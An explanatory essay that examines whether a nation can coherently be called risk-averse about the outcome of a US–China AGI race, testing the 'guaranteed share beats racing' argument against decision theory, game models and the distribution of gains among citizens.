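# Does a Nation Have a Risk Attitude Toward the Outcome of an AI Race?

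## The claim that nations should prefer a guaranteed share to a race

Companies and governments in the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Some analysts expect such systems to multiply the resources available to humanity, and some expect the first country to have them to dominate all others. A country that takes these expectations seriously has two broad options. It can refuse to share and gamble on becoming dominant (the race), or it can agree with its rival that each side will receive a guaranteed share of future AI-enabled resources (the deal).

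People often argue that nations should prefer a guaranteed share to a race because extra wealth matters less the more one already has. The second half of an immense fortune adds little to the first, while the loser of a race may end up with almost nothing. But this argument applies a fact about how individuals feel about risk to populations of hundreds of millions, and it is far from obvious that a population can have an attitude to risk in the way a person can. Whether nations should prefer the guaranteed share has some practical urgency, since prospects for talks on AI between the two countries have improved since their leaders discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

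### Gambles and utility curves

Suppose a household has a stake in a business that is equally likely to leave it with $1,000,000 or $10,000. This is a gamble, or lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Its average outcome is $505,000.

Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good it is for the household. A common choice is the base-ten logarithm, which for powers of ten is the number of zeros: 4 for $10,000, 5 for $100,000 and 6 for $1,000,000. The logarithm is concave, meaning that each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. Raising utility from 4 to 5 takes $90,000, and raising it from 5 to 6 takes another $900,000.

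The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is half of 6 plus half of 4, or 5. A sure $100,000 also has a utility of 5, so the household finds it exactly as good as the gamble, and $100,000 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. A household is risk-averse if it prefers a gamble's average outcome for certain to the gamble itself. This household is very risk-averse, since it would choose even a sure $101,000 over a gamble that pays $505,000 on average.

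The utility numbers have meaning only as descriptions of choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose ranking of gambles meets four conditions ranks them as if by the expected value of some utility function. A claim that a household or China has a logarithmic utility curve is therefore a claim about which gambles it would take and which it would refuse. Expected utility remains the prevailing theory of rational choice, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to it, since some forms of caution may be rational but fit no utility curve.

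### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on nanotechnology, presented a version of the argument in a 2018 talk in London and again in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Drexler begins with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. Growth of 50% barely reduces the conflict between them. If each starts with half and one then takes 90% of the enlarged total, the other falls from 0.50 to 0.15 of the original stock. After a thousandfold expansion, a party with 10% of the total has two hundred times what it started with.

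Drexler then converts resources to utility using a logarithmic curve, adopted "for illustrative purposes". On this curve, going from 50% to 90% of the enlarged total adds little utility compared with getting any substantial share. Because trying to grab more also risks conflict, Drexler concludes that the attempt has negative risk-adjusted value.

On a logarithmic curve, moving from a 50% share to a 90% share adds the same amount, about 0.26 units, whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold. Drexler concedes this in a footnote. On the same curve, a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year is worth as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million, though most people would care far more about the first. Drexler replies that people judge outcomes from their current position, and that one enormous leap differs from a series of small steps. That may be right, but it is a claim about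 psychology that goes beyond logarithmic utility.

If an attempt to win a larger share might fail, a large expansion of the total strengthens the case for a guaranteed share. Suppose a party can have half of the total for certain or try for 90%, and that failure leaves it where it began. After a thousandfold expansion, half is worth 3.00 units more than the starting point and 90% is worth 3.26 more, so the attempt is a bad gamble if the chance of failure is above roughly 8%. After growth of 50%, the corresponding gains are 0.18 and 0.43, and the attempt is worth making unless the chance of failure exceeds 59%. Success adds about the same amount to the guaranteed gain in both cases, but failure forfeits a guaranteed gain of 3.00 units in the first case and only 0.18 in the second.

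### The Forethought example

In March 2026, Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, presented the argument as an explicit gamble in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In the example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, exactly one of them will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner will hold 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both countries know this and believe they have an even chance of winning, and each has a utility equal to the base-ten logarithm of its resources.

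For either power, the race has an expected utility of 2 (half of 4 plus half of 0), the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is the race's certainty equivalent. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Both powers would still rather race than stay at 10 units forever, so a power that sees no deal on offer has reason to race.

The odds need not be even. If the United States wins with probability *p*, its expected utility from racing is 4*p* and its certainty equivalent is 10^(4*p*) units. China's certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1−*p*)) units. Each side accepts any division that gives it more than its certainty equivalent. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both certainty equivalents, and the two sides can negotiate how to divide it.

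| Chance that the US wins | Sure amount as good as the race, for the US | Sure amount as good as the race, for China | Surplus, as part of the total | US shares that both sides accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% | 1% to 99% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% | 39.8% to 99.97% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% | 63.1% to 99.98% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% | 91.2% to 99.99% |

The range of acceptable deals narrows almost entirely because the minimum for the United States, the stronger side, rises from 100 units to more than 9,000. China's minimum starts tiny and shrinks further. Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither's chance of winning exceeds about 92%. Above that, some deals are still acceptable to both, but they become increasingly unequal.

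Moorhouse also argues that the two powers should not wait. Suppose the odds are even today and news in the coming year will move them to 90% in favour of one side or the other. The surplus then falls from 9,800 units to about 6,016 whichever side the news favours. News could instead move lopsided odds back towards even, which would raise the surplus. But because the surplus curve is concave, waiting lowers the expected surplus, provided both sides already use all the information they have.

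These results depend on the shape of the utility curve. If utility were proportional to resources, the race at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units and the even split 5,000, so there would be no case for the deal. Any concave curve favours some sharing of the risk, but the degree varies greatly. If utility is the square root of resources, which is less sharply concave than the logarithm, the race at even odds is worth about 2,550 units, and the stronger side rejects an even split once its chance of winning passes 70%, compared with 92% for the logarithm. The argument therefore depends on how risk-averse a nation is, not only on whether it is risk-averse, and the essay settles this by assuming that both countries care about the order of magnitude of the resources they control.

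Readers raised other objections in reply to the essay's announcement on an online forum. Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that its categories of deals covered more than a small part of what wiser parties might agree to. Others preferred building superintelligence jointly, or agreeing not to build it until people know how to do so safely. Moorhouse is unsure whether anyone could enforce the deal against a power that had become confident of winning. Nobody in the exchange asked whose preferences the logarithmic curve describes.

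### The state as a single player

Formal models of the AI race make the same simplification. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, has only two players, both countries. Each chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace of development. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff *A* and the other a smaller payoff *B*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* to account for the added danger of catastrophe. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower one comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

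A country therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c* if it accelerates while its rival does not. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16. If *c* is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is 20, mutual restraint is stable as long as each trusts the other to hold back.

Abraham and colleagues average the payoffs directly in these formulas, without a utility curve. If *A* and *B* measured resources, the countries would be indifferent to risk. But the RAND researchers describe the first-mover payoff, *A*, as an expected present value already adjusted for uncertainty, so any national risk attitude is included in *A* before the analysis begins. Their list of limitations covers private firms, additional states, unequal payoffs and differing perceptions between the two countries, but not disagreement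 among the citizens of one country.

Other models follow the pattern. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give each state one self-interest made up of survival, prosperity and international position, and measure every outcome against a safe win, which is worth 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two players, whose incentive to rush disappears if the winner shares a certain percentage of the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat states as rational actors that put their own survival first, but they also consider domestic effects. They argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain unprecedented power at home, and that an American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. On that view, many citizens could end up worse off even if their country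 won the race.

Treating a state as one player is a reasonable shortcut for some purposes. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* notes that economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. Predicting whether Washington will race requires knowing the preferences of the people who will decide, and it hardly matters whether anyone else shares them. But the claim that the United States *should* prefer the deal because it is averse to risk requires preferences that belong to the country.

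### The premises

Written out in full, the argument for the deal has four premises:

1. There is a single scale on which one can place the outcomes for a nation, such as the quantity of resources it controls.
2. The citizens' preferences over gambles combine into one national ranking of gambles on that scale.
3. That ranking is risk-averse, and strongly enough to favour the deal at the actual odds and on the actual terms.
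4. One can judge leaders by the ranking, so that a leader who races when the ranking favours the deal fails the nation.

Drexler, Moorhouse and the modellers argue about the third premise or build it into their calculations, but they mostly take the first two for granted, and either of those could be false. The same nation can look cautious on one scale and bold on another, and economists have proved that some populations of rational people have no representative agent, meaning a single imaginary person whose preferences could stand in for theirs. If the second premise fails, the logarithmic curve in the Forethought example describes nobody, and the figure of 100 units applies only to a fictional person. The fourth premise could fail even if the other three hold, because a leader may owe citizens something other than following their collective attitude to risk.

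### What a well-defined national risk attitude would require

A national risk attitude would have to be a complete ranking of gambles, meaning that for any two gambles, it would put one above the other or count them as equally good. This requirement may be too strong. Many philosophers deny that a rational person must have a view on every comparison, and most decision theorists require only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. But if a nation's ranking did not compare the race with the guaranteed share, it would not help the nation choose between them.

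The ranking must also be consistent. If the deal ranks above the race and the race ranks above the present situation, the deal must rank above the present situation. Expected utility also requires what Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call cancellation, which means that a choice between two options should depend only on the circumstances in which they lead to different outcomes. If the race and the deal carry the same chance of an accident that ruins everyone in the same way, that accident should not affect the choice between them, however frightening it is.

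The ranking must also stay the same when the wording changes. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) found that people tend to avoid risk when they see outcomes as gains and seek it when they see them as losses, so two descriptions of the same problem can produce opposite choices. A government could present a treaty as a guaranteed half of the future or as the surrender of half of it. If the public favours the treaty under one description and the race under the other, a pollster who records both answers has not found an attitude that a leader could follow.

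Finally, a nation's ranking of gambles has to come from its citizens. A dictator's private ranking might be complete, consistent and unaffected by wording without being the nation's. At a minimum, if every citizen prefers one gamble to another, the nation's ranking must put the first gamble higher, a condition economists call the ex ante Pareto principle. The principle settles the choice between the race and the deal only when the citizens are unanimous.

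## What a nation would be risk-averse about

Risk aversion is always about some quantity. The household with a stake in a business is risk-averse about dollars, and the outcomes of its gamble are easy to average because dollars can be added and divided. It is unclear what it would mean to average the outcomes of an AI race, which include wealth, military dominance and the survival of a system of government.

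### Equal steps

The political scientist Barry O'Neill raised this problem for the study of war and diplomacy in general in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (1998, later published in *International Studies Quarterly*). Scholars in that field often explain events by the risk attitudes of leaders or states, and they usually borrow economists' definition, which is based on concave utility. O'Neill pointed out that concavity is defined by comparing steps of equal size, so the term has a meaning only where one can identify such steps.

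Dollars come in equal steps, because the dollar that turns $2 into $3 also turns $5 into $6. So does unemployment, since a rise from 4% to 7% puts as many additional people out of work as a rise from 10% to 13%. IQ scores do not, because nobody can say in what sense going from 60 to 70 equals going from 130 to 140. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty or join a war usually has several aims at once, and even if some of them come in equal steps, the combination does not. On O'Neill's view, calling the government risk-averse about the treaty is therefore meaningless until someone supplies a scale with equal steps.

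Often there are several scales to choose from, and they can give opposite verdicts. In O'Neill's example, a person invests $10,000 for ten years at an annual interest rate that they learn only after investing. Their utility is the rate raised to the power 3/2, so each extra percentage point adds more than the one before. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 6% or 14%. This investor finds the gamble exactly as good as a sure 10.4%, which is above the average rate of 10%, and is therefore risk-seeking about interest rates. But 6% turns the $10,000 into $17,908 and 14% turns it into $37,072, an average of $27,490, while a sure 10.4% yields only about $26,900. The investor would exchange the gamble for less than its average payout, and is therefore risk-averse about money. (If both possible rates were below about 5.9%, the investor would be risk-seeking on both scales.)

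O'Neill rejects the objection that money is what the investor really wants, because people want money in order to spend it. If this investor is saving for a vacation whose length does not rise in proportion to the money, they could be risk-seeking again about days of vacation. A risk attitude in the economists' sense is therefore a relation between someone's choices and a scale.

### Attempts to measure the risk attitudes of states

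Political scientists have nevertheless tried to measure the risk attitudes of states. In his original theory of war, from the early 1980s, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita assumed that a national leader faced three possible outcomes: defeat, the status quo and victory. He placed them at equal distances along a line and called the leader risk-averse if the utility curve through the three points bulged upwards. O'Neill objects that nothing makes these distances equal.

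Whether a leader counts as risk-averse also depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. Suppose a leader's utility is 0 for defeat, 60 for the status quo and 100 for victory. The leader counts as risk-averse because the middle outcome has a utility above 50. If the analyst splits defeat into losing badly, losing, and losing indecisively, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and spaces the five outcomes equally, the middle outcome becomes losing indecisively. Its utility is only 10, so the same leader now counts as risk-seeking. Losing an AI race could likewise mean slower growth, dependence on a rival's technology or outright subjugation, so whether a nation counts as cautious could depend on whether the analyst lists one kind of defeat or three.

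Bueno de Mesquita (1985), in *The War Trap Revisited*, built concave and convex utility curves into a revised theory, and James Morrow developed the approach in 1987. They inferred a state's risk attitude from how vulnerable its policies left it. For each policy open to the state, they added up what every other state could expect to gain by attacking it. If the total ranged from 2 to 10 across these policies and was 4 under the state's actual policy, the state had gone three quarters of the way from the most vulnerable position to the safest, and it counted as fairly risk-averse. O'Neill replies that a state may be safe through luck, or because it liked the policy for other reasons.

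*International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk* (Weitsman and Shambaugh, 2002) used Bueno de Mesquita's indicator and found that democracies are more risk-averse whatever their strategic situation, while states moving from autocracy to democracy take more risks than stable democracies do. If O'Neill is right, the finding may mean only that the policies democracies favour also make them unattractive targets. In that case, it would not be a reason to expect the United States to be careful in an AI race. *War What Is It Good For*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called the original theory "parsimonious, wrong, and useful" because its results closely match the record of wars. That is a reason to use the theory for forecasting, but accurate forecasts would not show that the indicator measures an attitude to risk.

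Other scholars infer that a nation likes risk when it chooses an uncertain course, as Britain and France did when they intervened at Suez in 1956. O'Neill shows the error with an exam question about a risk-averse person who can have either a sure outcome with a utility of 100 or an even gamble with an expected utility of 100. Students tend to say that the person will take the sure outcome, but the person is indifferent, because the utilities already include any dislike of risk. A risk-averse person takes the gamble whenever its expected utility is higher. On the logarithmic curve of the Forethought example, a risk-averse United States would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed 92%, so a decision to race would not show that the country, or its president, liked risk. O'Neill also suspects that hindsight affects which decisions scholars cite as risky, since most of them went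 badly. Scholars are likely to examine Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs and to pass over his blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis.

### Resources, rank and security

A modeller can avoid the problem by stipulating a scale. In James Fearon's 1995 model of war, states fight over territory, which is measured in equal steps. O'Neill doesn't object to this, but asks how far the model's conclusions about risk apply to disputes over anything else. The Forethought example also stipulates a scale, in units of resources, so the same question applies to it.

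Even if only resources matter, a country's risk attitude depends on how they are counted. A country with logarithmic utility is strongly risk-averse about the amount of resources it has. But if resources are counted in orders of magnitude, meaning the number of times they have multiplied by ten, its utility is a straight line and it has no aversion to risk. The race at even odds yields four orders of magnitude or none, an average of two, and the country finds it exactly as good as a sure two. Moorhouse assumed that the two countries care about orders of magnitude, so they are risk-neutral on the scale they care about.

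The country's choices are the same either way. It still prefers an even split, worth 3.7 orders of magnitude, to a race worth two. O'Neill's argument is therefore not an objection to the deal itself, but it does undermine defending the deal on the ground that nations, like people, are generally risk-averse. That claim has no content until one names a scale, and people's caution about money is not evidence of caution about something else. The case for the deal needs a narrower claim about how good the guaranteed share is compared with winning and with losing.

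The answer can be different for someone who cares about rank among powers. Say that sole first place is worth 1, second place 0, and a shared first place some amount *t* from 0 to 1. A race that the country wins with probability *p* is worth *p*, so the deal is better only if *t* is greater than *p*. Someone who values only being the sole leader sets *t* at zero and prefers any chance of victory to an equal share, however rich that share would make the country. This person need not enjoy risk to prefer the race, because the deal offers nothing they value. If both governments care only about rank, agree on the odds and value a shared first place at one half, their utilities add up to 1 in every outcome. No deal can then make both of them better off than the race, so the large surplus in the Forethought example disappears.

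Drexler acknowledges in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that concern for relative status can limit cooperation, but writes that vast resources soften this effect because even a very unequal division can leave everyone with a high standard of living. Drexler offers no such remedy for the value people place on power over others.

Most people presumably care about both wealth and rank. Suppose a country's utility is the logarithm of its resources plus a bonus for being the sole leader. At even odds, it prefers the race to an even split only if the bonus is worth at least as much as a 2,500-fold increase in resources. With a 70% chance of winning, the bonus has to be worth a 19-fold increase, and with a 90% chance, an increase of 29%. The more confident a country is of winning, the less it has to value being first in order to race.

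Security differs from wealth because it often depends on whether a rival can impose its will. A country that cares only about security can choose between the race and the deal by comparing probabilities. Let *p* be its chance of winning the race, *q* the chance that the deal holds, and *s* its chance of ending up safe if the deal breaks down. The deal is better if *q* + (1 − *q*)*s* is greater than *p*. If the odds are even today and a breakdown would merely restart an even race, any chance of the deal holding is enough. But a country that has a 90% chance of winning today, and would have only an even chance after a breakdown, needs to be more than 80% sure that the deal will hold. Drexler argues that a stable defence is possible even between parties with very unequal resources, but says that the question needs more work. If he is right, the deal could appeal to a country that does not care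 about wealth. Otherwise, even an enormous guaranteed share would not reassure a country that fears domination.

### Diminishing welfare and dislike of risk

The popular argument starts from the claim that the second half of an immense fortune does less good than the first. That claim is about certain outcomes, so drawing a conclusion about gambles from it requires an extra assumption.

Franz Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, separates a person's welfare, meaning how good an outcome is for them, from their attitude to risk in welfare. People can have the same concave utility curve for wealth, and so accept and refuse the same gambles, for different reasons. One person may gain less welfare from each extra dollar than from the one before and be neutral about risk in welfare. Another may gain the same welfare from every dollar but dislike risk in welfare. A third may combine milder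 forms of both. A fourth may gain more welfare from each extra dollar than from the one before, but dislike risk in welfare strongly enough to produce the same curve.

The assumption that equates welfare with utility is what Dietrich calls Intrinsic Risk Neutrality. It requires a person to find any gamble exactly as good as receiving its average welfare for certain. If a person meets this condition and has a smooth welfare curve, their welfare and utility coincide, and diminishing marginal welfare from wealth implies risk aversion about wealth, though it may not for other people.

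Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, show how to combine the two parts. They use a second good to measure the value of money when nothing is uncertain, and require that owning more of that good never change which money gambles a person prefers. The utility curve is then determined by a welfare curve and a constant, α, that measures the person's attitude to risk in welfare. A positive α means the person dislikes such risk, zero means they are neutral and a negative α means they like it. If welfare is the natural logarithm of resources *R*, utility is log *R* when α is zero and (1 − *R*^(−α))/α otherwise. The table applies this to the race in the Forethought example.

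| Attitude to risk in welfare | α | Utility rises with | Sure amount as good as the race at even odds | Chance of winning above which the country refuses an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 1 | −1/*R* | 2 | 99.99% |
| Neutral | 0 | log *R* | 100 | 92% |
| Some liking | −0.5 | √*R* | 2,550 | 70% |
| Stronger liking | −1 | *R* | 5,000.5 | 50% |

Welfare follows the same logarithmic curve in every row, so the second half of the fortune adds little welfare in any of the four countries. Yet the country in the last row is as willing to gamble with resources as if every unit added the same welfare. Diminishing marginal welfare therefore does not settle the choice between the race and the deal. Treating a logarithmic welfare curve as a utility curve assumes that α is zero, which may be a reasonable guess but needs a separate defence.

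Some theorists reject the separation. As Dietrich reports, the economist John Harsanyi held that welfare just is the utility that a person's choices between gambles reveal, and the philosopher John Broome has defended a similar view. This view closes the gap in the popular argument, but it also means that the diminishing value of wealth is no longer independent evidence for the deal, because one has to know which gambles a nation would accept before one can say that extra wealth matters less to it.

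For a nation, the welfare at stake is that of its citizens, but the attitude to risk may be that of the government making the decision.

### Two definitions that need no scale

O'Neill proposes two ways to describe risk attitudes that don't require equal steps between outcomes. The first compares two actors, A and B. It pairs each outcome for A with a corresponding outcome for B and plots B's utilities against A's. If the points form a concave curve, B is more risk-averse than A, so whenever A prefers a sure outcome to a gamble, B also prefers the corresponding sure outcome to the corresponding gamble.

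To compare the two countries' risk aversion about the race, one would pair an American victory with a Chinese victory, an American defeat with a Chinese defeat, and the deal with itself. The comparison doesn't require measuring these outcomes in units of wealth or power. With only three outcomes, it depends only on the chance of winning at which each country finds the race and the deal equally good. If the United States would race at any chance of winning above 70%, and China only above 90%, China is more risk-averse about this choice.

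A comparison of this kind would support a claim that one country is more cautious than another, or than it was ten years earlier, but not that a nation is risk-averse in absolute terms. A country needs to know only its threshold and its odds of winning to know whether it prefers the race. But the threshold does not explain why it is high or low. China's could be higher because its people dislike gambling, or because defeat would be worse for them than for Americans.

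O'Neill's evidence that relative caution is a stable trait comes from individuals. Psychologists asked students what chance of success someone should require before giving up a safe medical career for music, and management researchers gave executives fictitious memos from the boss that called for a risky decision. People were fairly consistent within one kind of danger, such as physical or financial, but less so across kinds. Even if nations were as consistent as these individuals, a country's record in trade disputes or border conflicts would be a poor guide to its caution about AI.

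O'Neill's second definition, which goes back to Scott Richard's 1975 work, uses two goods. Suppose someone would like a sports car and a speedboat. One gamble gives an even chance of both or neither, and the other gives an even chance of only the car or only the boat. Each gamble gives a 50% chance of the car and a 50% chance of the boat, so the choice between the gambles does not depend on which good the person likes more. Someone who prefers to be sure of getting one good is risk-averse, and someone who prefers both or neither is risk-seeking. In symbols, a risk-averse person has *u*(car) + *u*(boat) > *u*(both) + *u*(neither).

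In an AI race, the two goods might be wealth and security. A race at even odds is close to a gamble on both or neither, since the winner would be rich and safe and the loser might be poor and at the winner's mercy. If a nation would rather be sure of getting one good than gamble on both, and finds the deal at least as good as either wealth alone or security alone, then it must prefer the deal to the race. This is probably the cleanest way to repair the popular argument, because it gives "risk-averse" a meaning without requiring the outcomes to lie on a single scale.

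But nations might not pass this test. Suppose having both security and wealth is worth 10 and having neither is worth 0. If security alone is worth 7 and wealth alone is worth 4, the nation is risk-averse, because the two add up to 11, which is more than 10. But if a dominated country cannot keep its wealth, wealth alone might be worth only 1. The total would then be 8, making the nation risk-seeking, though it could still prefer a deal that delivered a fair amount of both. O'Neill excludes goods that are useful only together, like left and right shoes, and wealth and security may be partly of that kind.

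The same difficulty arises in Clifton Morgan and Glenn Palmer's theory of foreign policy, in which states pursue security and their other goals, and utility is the product of the two amounts, each raised to some positive power. O'Neill shows that every such state is risk-seeking. For example, if both powers are one half and each good can be at level 1 or level 4, utility is 4 when both goods are high, 1 when both are low, and 2 when one is high and the other low. The state therefore prefers an even chance of both high or both low, with an expected utility of 2.5, to an even chance of the two mixed outcomes, with an expected utility of 2, even though the concave square root makes it risk-averse about each good separately.

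*A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion* (Yonatan Aumann, 2016) later strengthened the second definition. It proves that when there are many goods, the verdict doesn't depend on how an analyst sorts them into two groups, as long as a person's ranking of sure amounts within each group is unaffected by what they have of the rest. It also proves that the test agrees with ordinary concavity if outcomes are measured on a scale built from the person's own trade-offs between sure things. For a nation, building that scale would require knowing how much wealth the country would give up for a given gain in security when nothing is uncertain, and its citizens might give very different answers.

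## Citizens who gain and lose differently from the same outcome

Two citizens can agree about the value of wealth, the danger of gambling and the odds of victory and still disagree about the race, for example because one owns shares in AI companies and the other is about to lose a job to AI. A citizen's exposure is what that citizen would have if the nation won, lost or took the deal. A national total, such as the 10,000 units in the Forethought example, is not enough to work out each citizen's exposure.

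### When everyone agrees with the national curve

Differences between citizens don't matter if all citizens have logarithmic utility and each holds a fixed fraction *f* of the nation's resources *R* in every outcome. A citizen's utility is then log(*fR*) = log *f* + log *R*. The term log *f* is the same whether the nation wins, loses or takes the deal, so it drops out of any comparison between them. Every citizen's ranking of the race and the deal therefore matches the ranking given by the national curve. In the Forethought example, someone who always holds a millionth of the country's resources values the race the same as a guaranteed millionth of 100 units, while the deal gives them a millionth of 5,000.

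A billionaire and a cleaner would agree about the race, however unequal their fractions, as long as neither fraction changed with the outcome. The proof also works for square-root utility, because √(*fR*) is √*f* times √*R*, and multiplying both sides of a comparison by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, considers the case in which everyone is as well off as everyone else, whatever happens. He writes that the population is then "similar to just one person taking a risk", and that society should rank gambles by the expected utility on which its members agree. Human extinction, which all citizens would share, comes close to this case. Wealth from AI probably does not, since victory, defeat and a deal would enrich different people. When a citizen's fraction changes with the outcome, log *f* no longer drops out,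 and the citizen has to weigh changes in the nation's total against changes in their own fraction of it.

### Three groups with the same utility curve

Suppose a nation has three groups of equal size: owners, wage earners and exposed citizens. Each citizen's utility is the base-ten logarithm of their resources, and everyone believes the nation has an even chance of winning the race. Owners have shares and property, some of it abroad, so they would still be rich after a defeat. Wage earners have little in any outcome. Exposed citizens depend on public payments from the nation's AI wealth. These payments would be generous after a victory, fairly generous under the deal and almost nothing after a defeat.

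The table shows what one member of each group would have. At even odds, the race's certainty equivalent is the square root of the product of the two possible amounts. The last row describes an imaginary agent who holds the totals and has the same utility curve.

| | Nation wins | Nation loses | Deal | Sure amount as good as the race | Chance of winning above which the race is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
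| Owners | 20,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 42% |
| Wage earners | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 28% |
| Exposed citizens | 9,991 | 1 | 6,000 | about 100 | 94% |
| One agent with the totals | 30,000 | 5,005 | 15,005 | about 12,254 | 61% |

Owners and wage earners, who make up two thirds of the nation, prefer the race, but the agent with the totals prefers the deal. This conflict arises at any chance of winning between 42% and 61%, not only at even odds. The three groups agree only if the chance is below 28%, when they all prefer the deal, or above 94%, when they all prefer the race.

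Everyone in this nation has the same attitude toward risk. Owners prefer the race because it raises their share of the total whether the nation wins or loses, from 60% under the deal to 67% after a victory or 99.9% after a defeat. On the national curve, the deal is better than the race by 0.088 units of utility, but the larger share is worth 0.134 units to owners, so they prefer the race by 0.046. Wage earners prefer it by 0.079. The exposed citizens prefer the deal by 1.78 units, far more than the other two groups' preferences combined, and could pay the others to accept it.

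The citizens cannot all disagree with the national curve in this example. When everyone has logarithmic utility, their certainty equivalents never add up to more than the certainty equivalent of a single agent who holds the totals. Here they add up to about 10,106. Since the deal provides 15,005, at least one group must prefer it, though that group may be a small minority.

### Concentrated losses and gains

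How a loss is spread can matter more than its size. Suppose that all citizens start with the same resources, that utility is the base-ten logarithm of resources, and that the nation loses 9% of its total. If everyone loses 9%, average utility falls by 0.041. If one citizen in ten loses 90% and the others lose nothing, the national loss is the same, but average utility falls by 0.1. Someone who didn't know whether they would be in the unlucky tenth would find this as bad as a loss of about 21% for everyone.

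Mankiw (1986), in *The Equity Premium and the Concentration of Aggregate Shocks*, showed that economists can badly misjudge risk aversion from national data when losses are concentrated on a few people. American shares had returned about six percentage points a year more than safe assets. To explain this premium with a single representative consumer, economists needed a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 30 (logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1), which most of them considered implausible.

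In Mankiw's model, good and bad times are equally likely, and average consumption is 5% lower in bad times. Investors can buy a bet that loses $1 in bad times and pays more than $1 in good times. If everyone's consumption falls by 5%, investors with logarithmic utility require the bet to pay about $1.05. If the whole loss falls on a tenth of the population, whose consumption halves, they require $1.10. Nobody knows in advance who will be in that tenth or can insure against it. The premium, meaning the payoff above $1, almost doubles even though the national loss and the utility curve are the same. For investors with a relative risk aversion coefficient of 6, the same concentration multiplies the premium by 17.5.

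An economist who looked only at national consumption would therefore conclude that these people were much more risk-averse than they are. (If utility is quadratic, concentration leaves the premium unchanged, because the value of an extra dollar falls in a straight line as consumption rises.) Mankiw thought recessions work roughly this way. Consumption per person of services and non-durable goods fell by only 20% between 1929 and 1933, but some people presumably suffered far larger losses.

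In the three-group nation, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose an analyst knows only the totals and sees a majority choose the race. An agent with square-root utility would value the race at about 14,878 units and the deal at 15,005, and so would still take the deal. The analyst would conclude that the nation was less risk-averse than square-root utility implies, even though every citizen has logarithmic utility, which is more risk-averse. A nation's choices are therefore poor evidence of its citizens' attitude to risk unless one also knows their exposures.

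Concentrated gains are also a problem. In the Forethought example, each country has 10 units today and would have 10,000 after a victory. Suppose a tenth of the citizens get the whole gain from AI and the rest stay where they are, while a defeat hurts everyone in proportion. For a citizen with an equal chance of being anyone in the country, victory is then only as good as 25 units shared equally. Racing at even odds is as good as about 5 units, half of what the country has today, whereas with equal shares it was as good as ten times what the country has today. The deal that gives each country 5,000 units is as good as about 23 if the same tenth takes all of the gain. This citizen would still prefer the deal to the race, but would now prefer the present situation to the race as well.

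A national curve drawn over totals leaves all of this out, and it can even favour concentrated losses. Suppose one policy is certain to take 90% of the resources of one citizen in ten, while another carries a 9% chance of taking 90% from everyone at once. Before anyone knows who will lose, every citizen prefers the second policy, since it gives them a 9% chance of the loss instead of a 10% chance. But an agent who looks only at the total sees the first policy as a sure loss of 9%, which is a loss of 0.041 units on the national curve, and the second as an expected loss of 0.09 units. The agent therefore picks the policy that every citizen likes less, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle. Fleurbaey notes that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney made a similar point in 1980: a planner determined to avoid catastrophes ends up concentrating risk on a few people. Both Fleurbaey and Keeney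 oppose concentrating risk in this way.

### Not knowing who will gain

The citizens in Mankiw's model have no idea who will bear the loss, while the members of the three groups know exactly what they would have. Most people know something about their own prospects but not everything, and what they know can decide which option has a majority.

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, give an example in which no one is averse to risk. In it, 100 people vote on whether to open their country to trade. Forty work in a sector that will benefit and 60 in a sector that will suffer, but 20 of those 60 will be able to move to the growing sector and benefit too. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2, so the reform brings a net gain. If everyone knew whether they would gain or lose, it would pass by 60 votes to 40.

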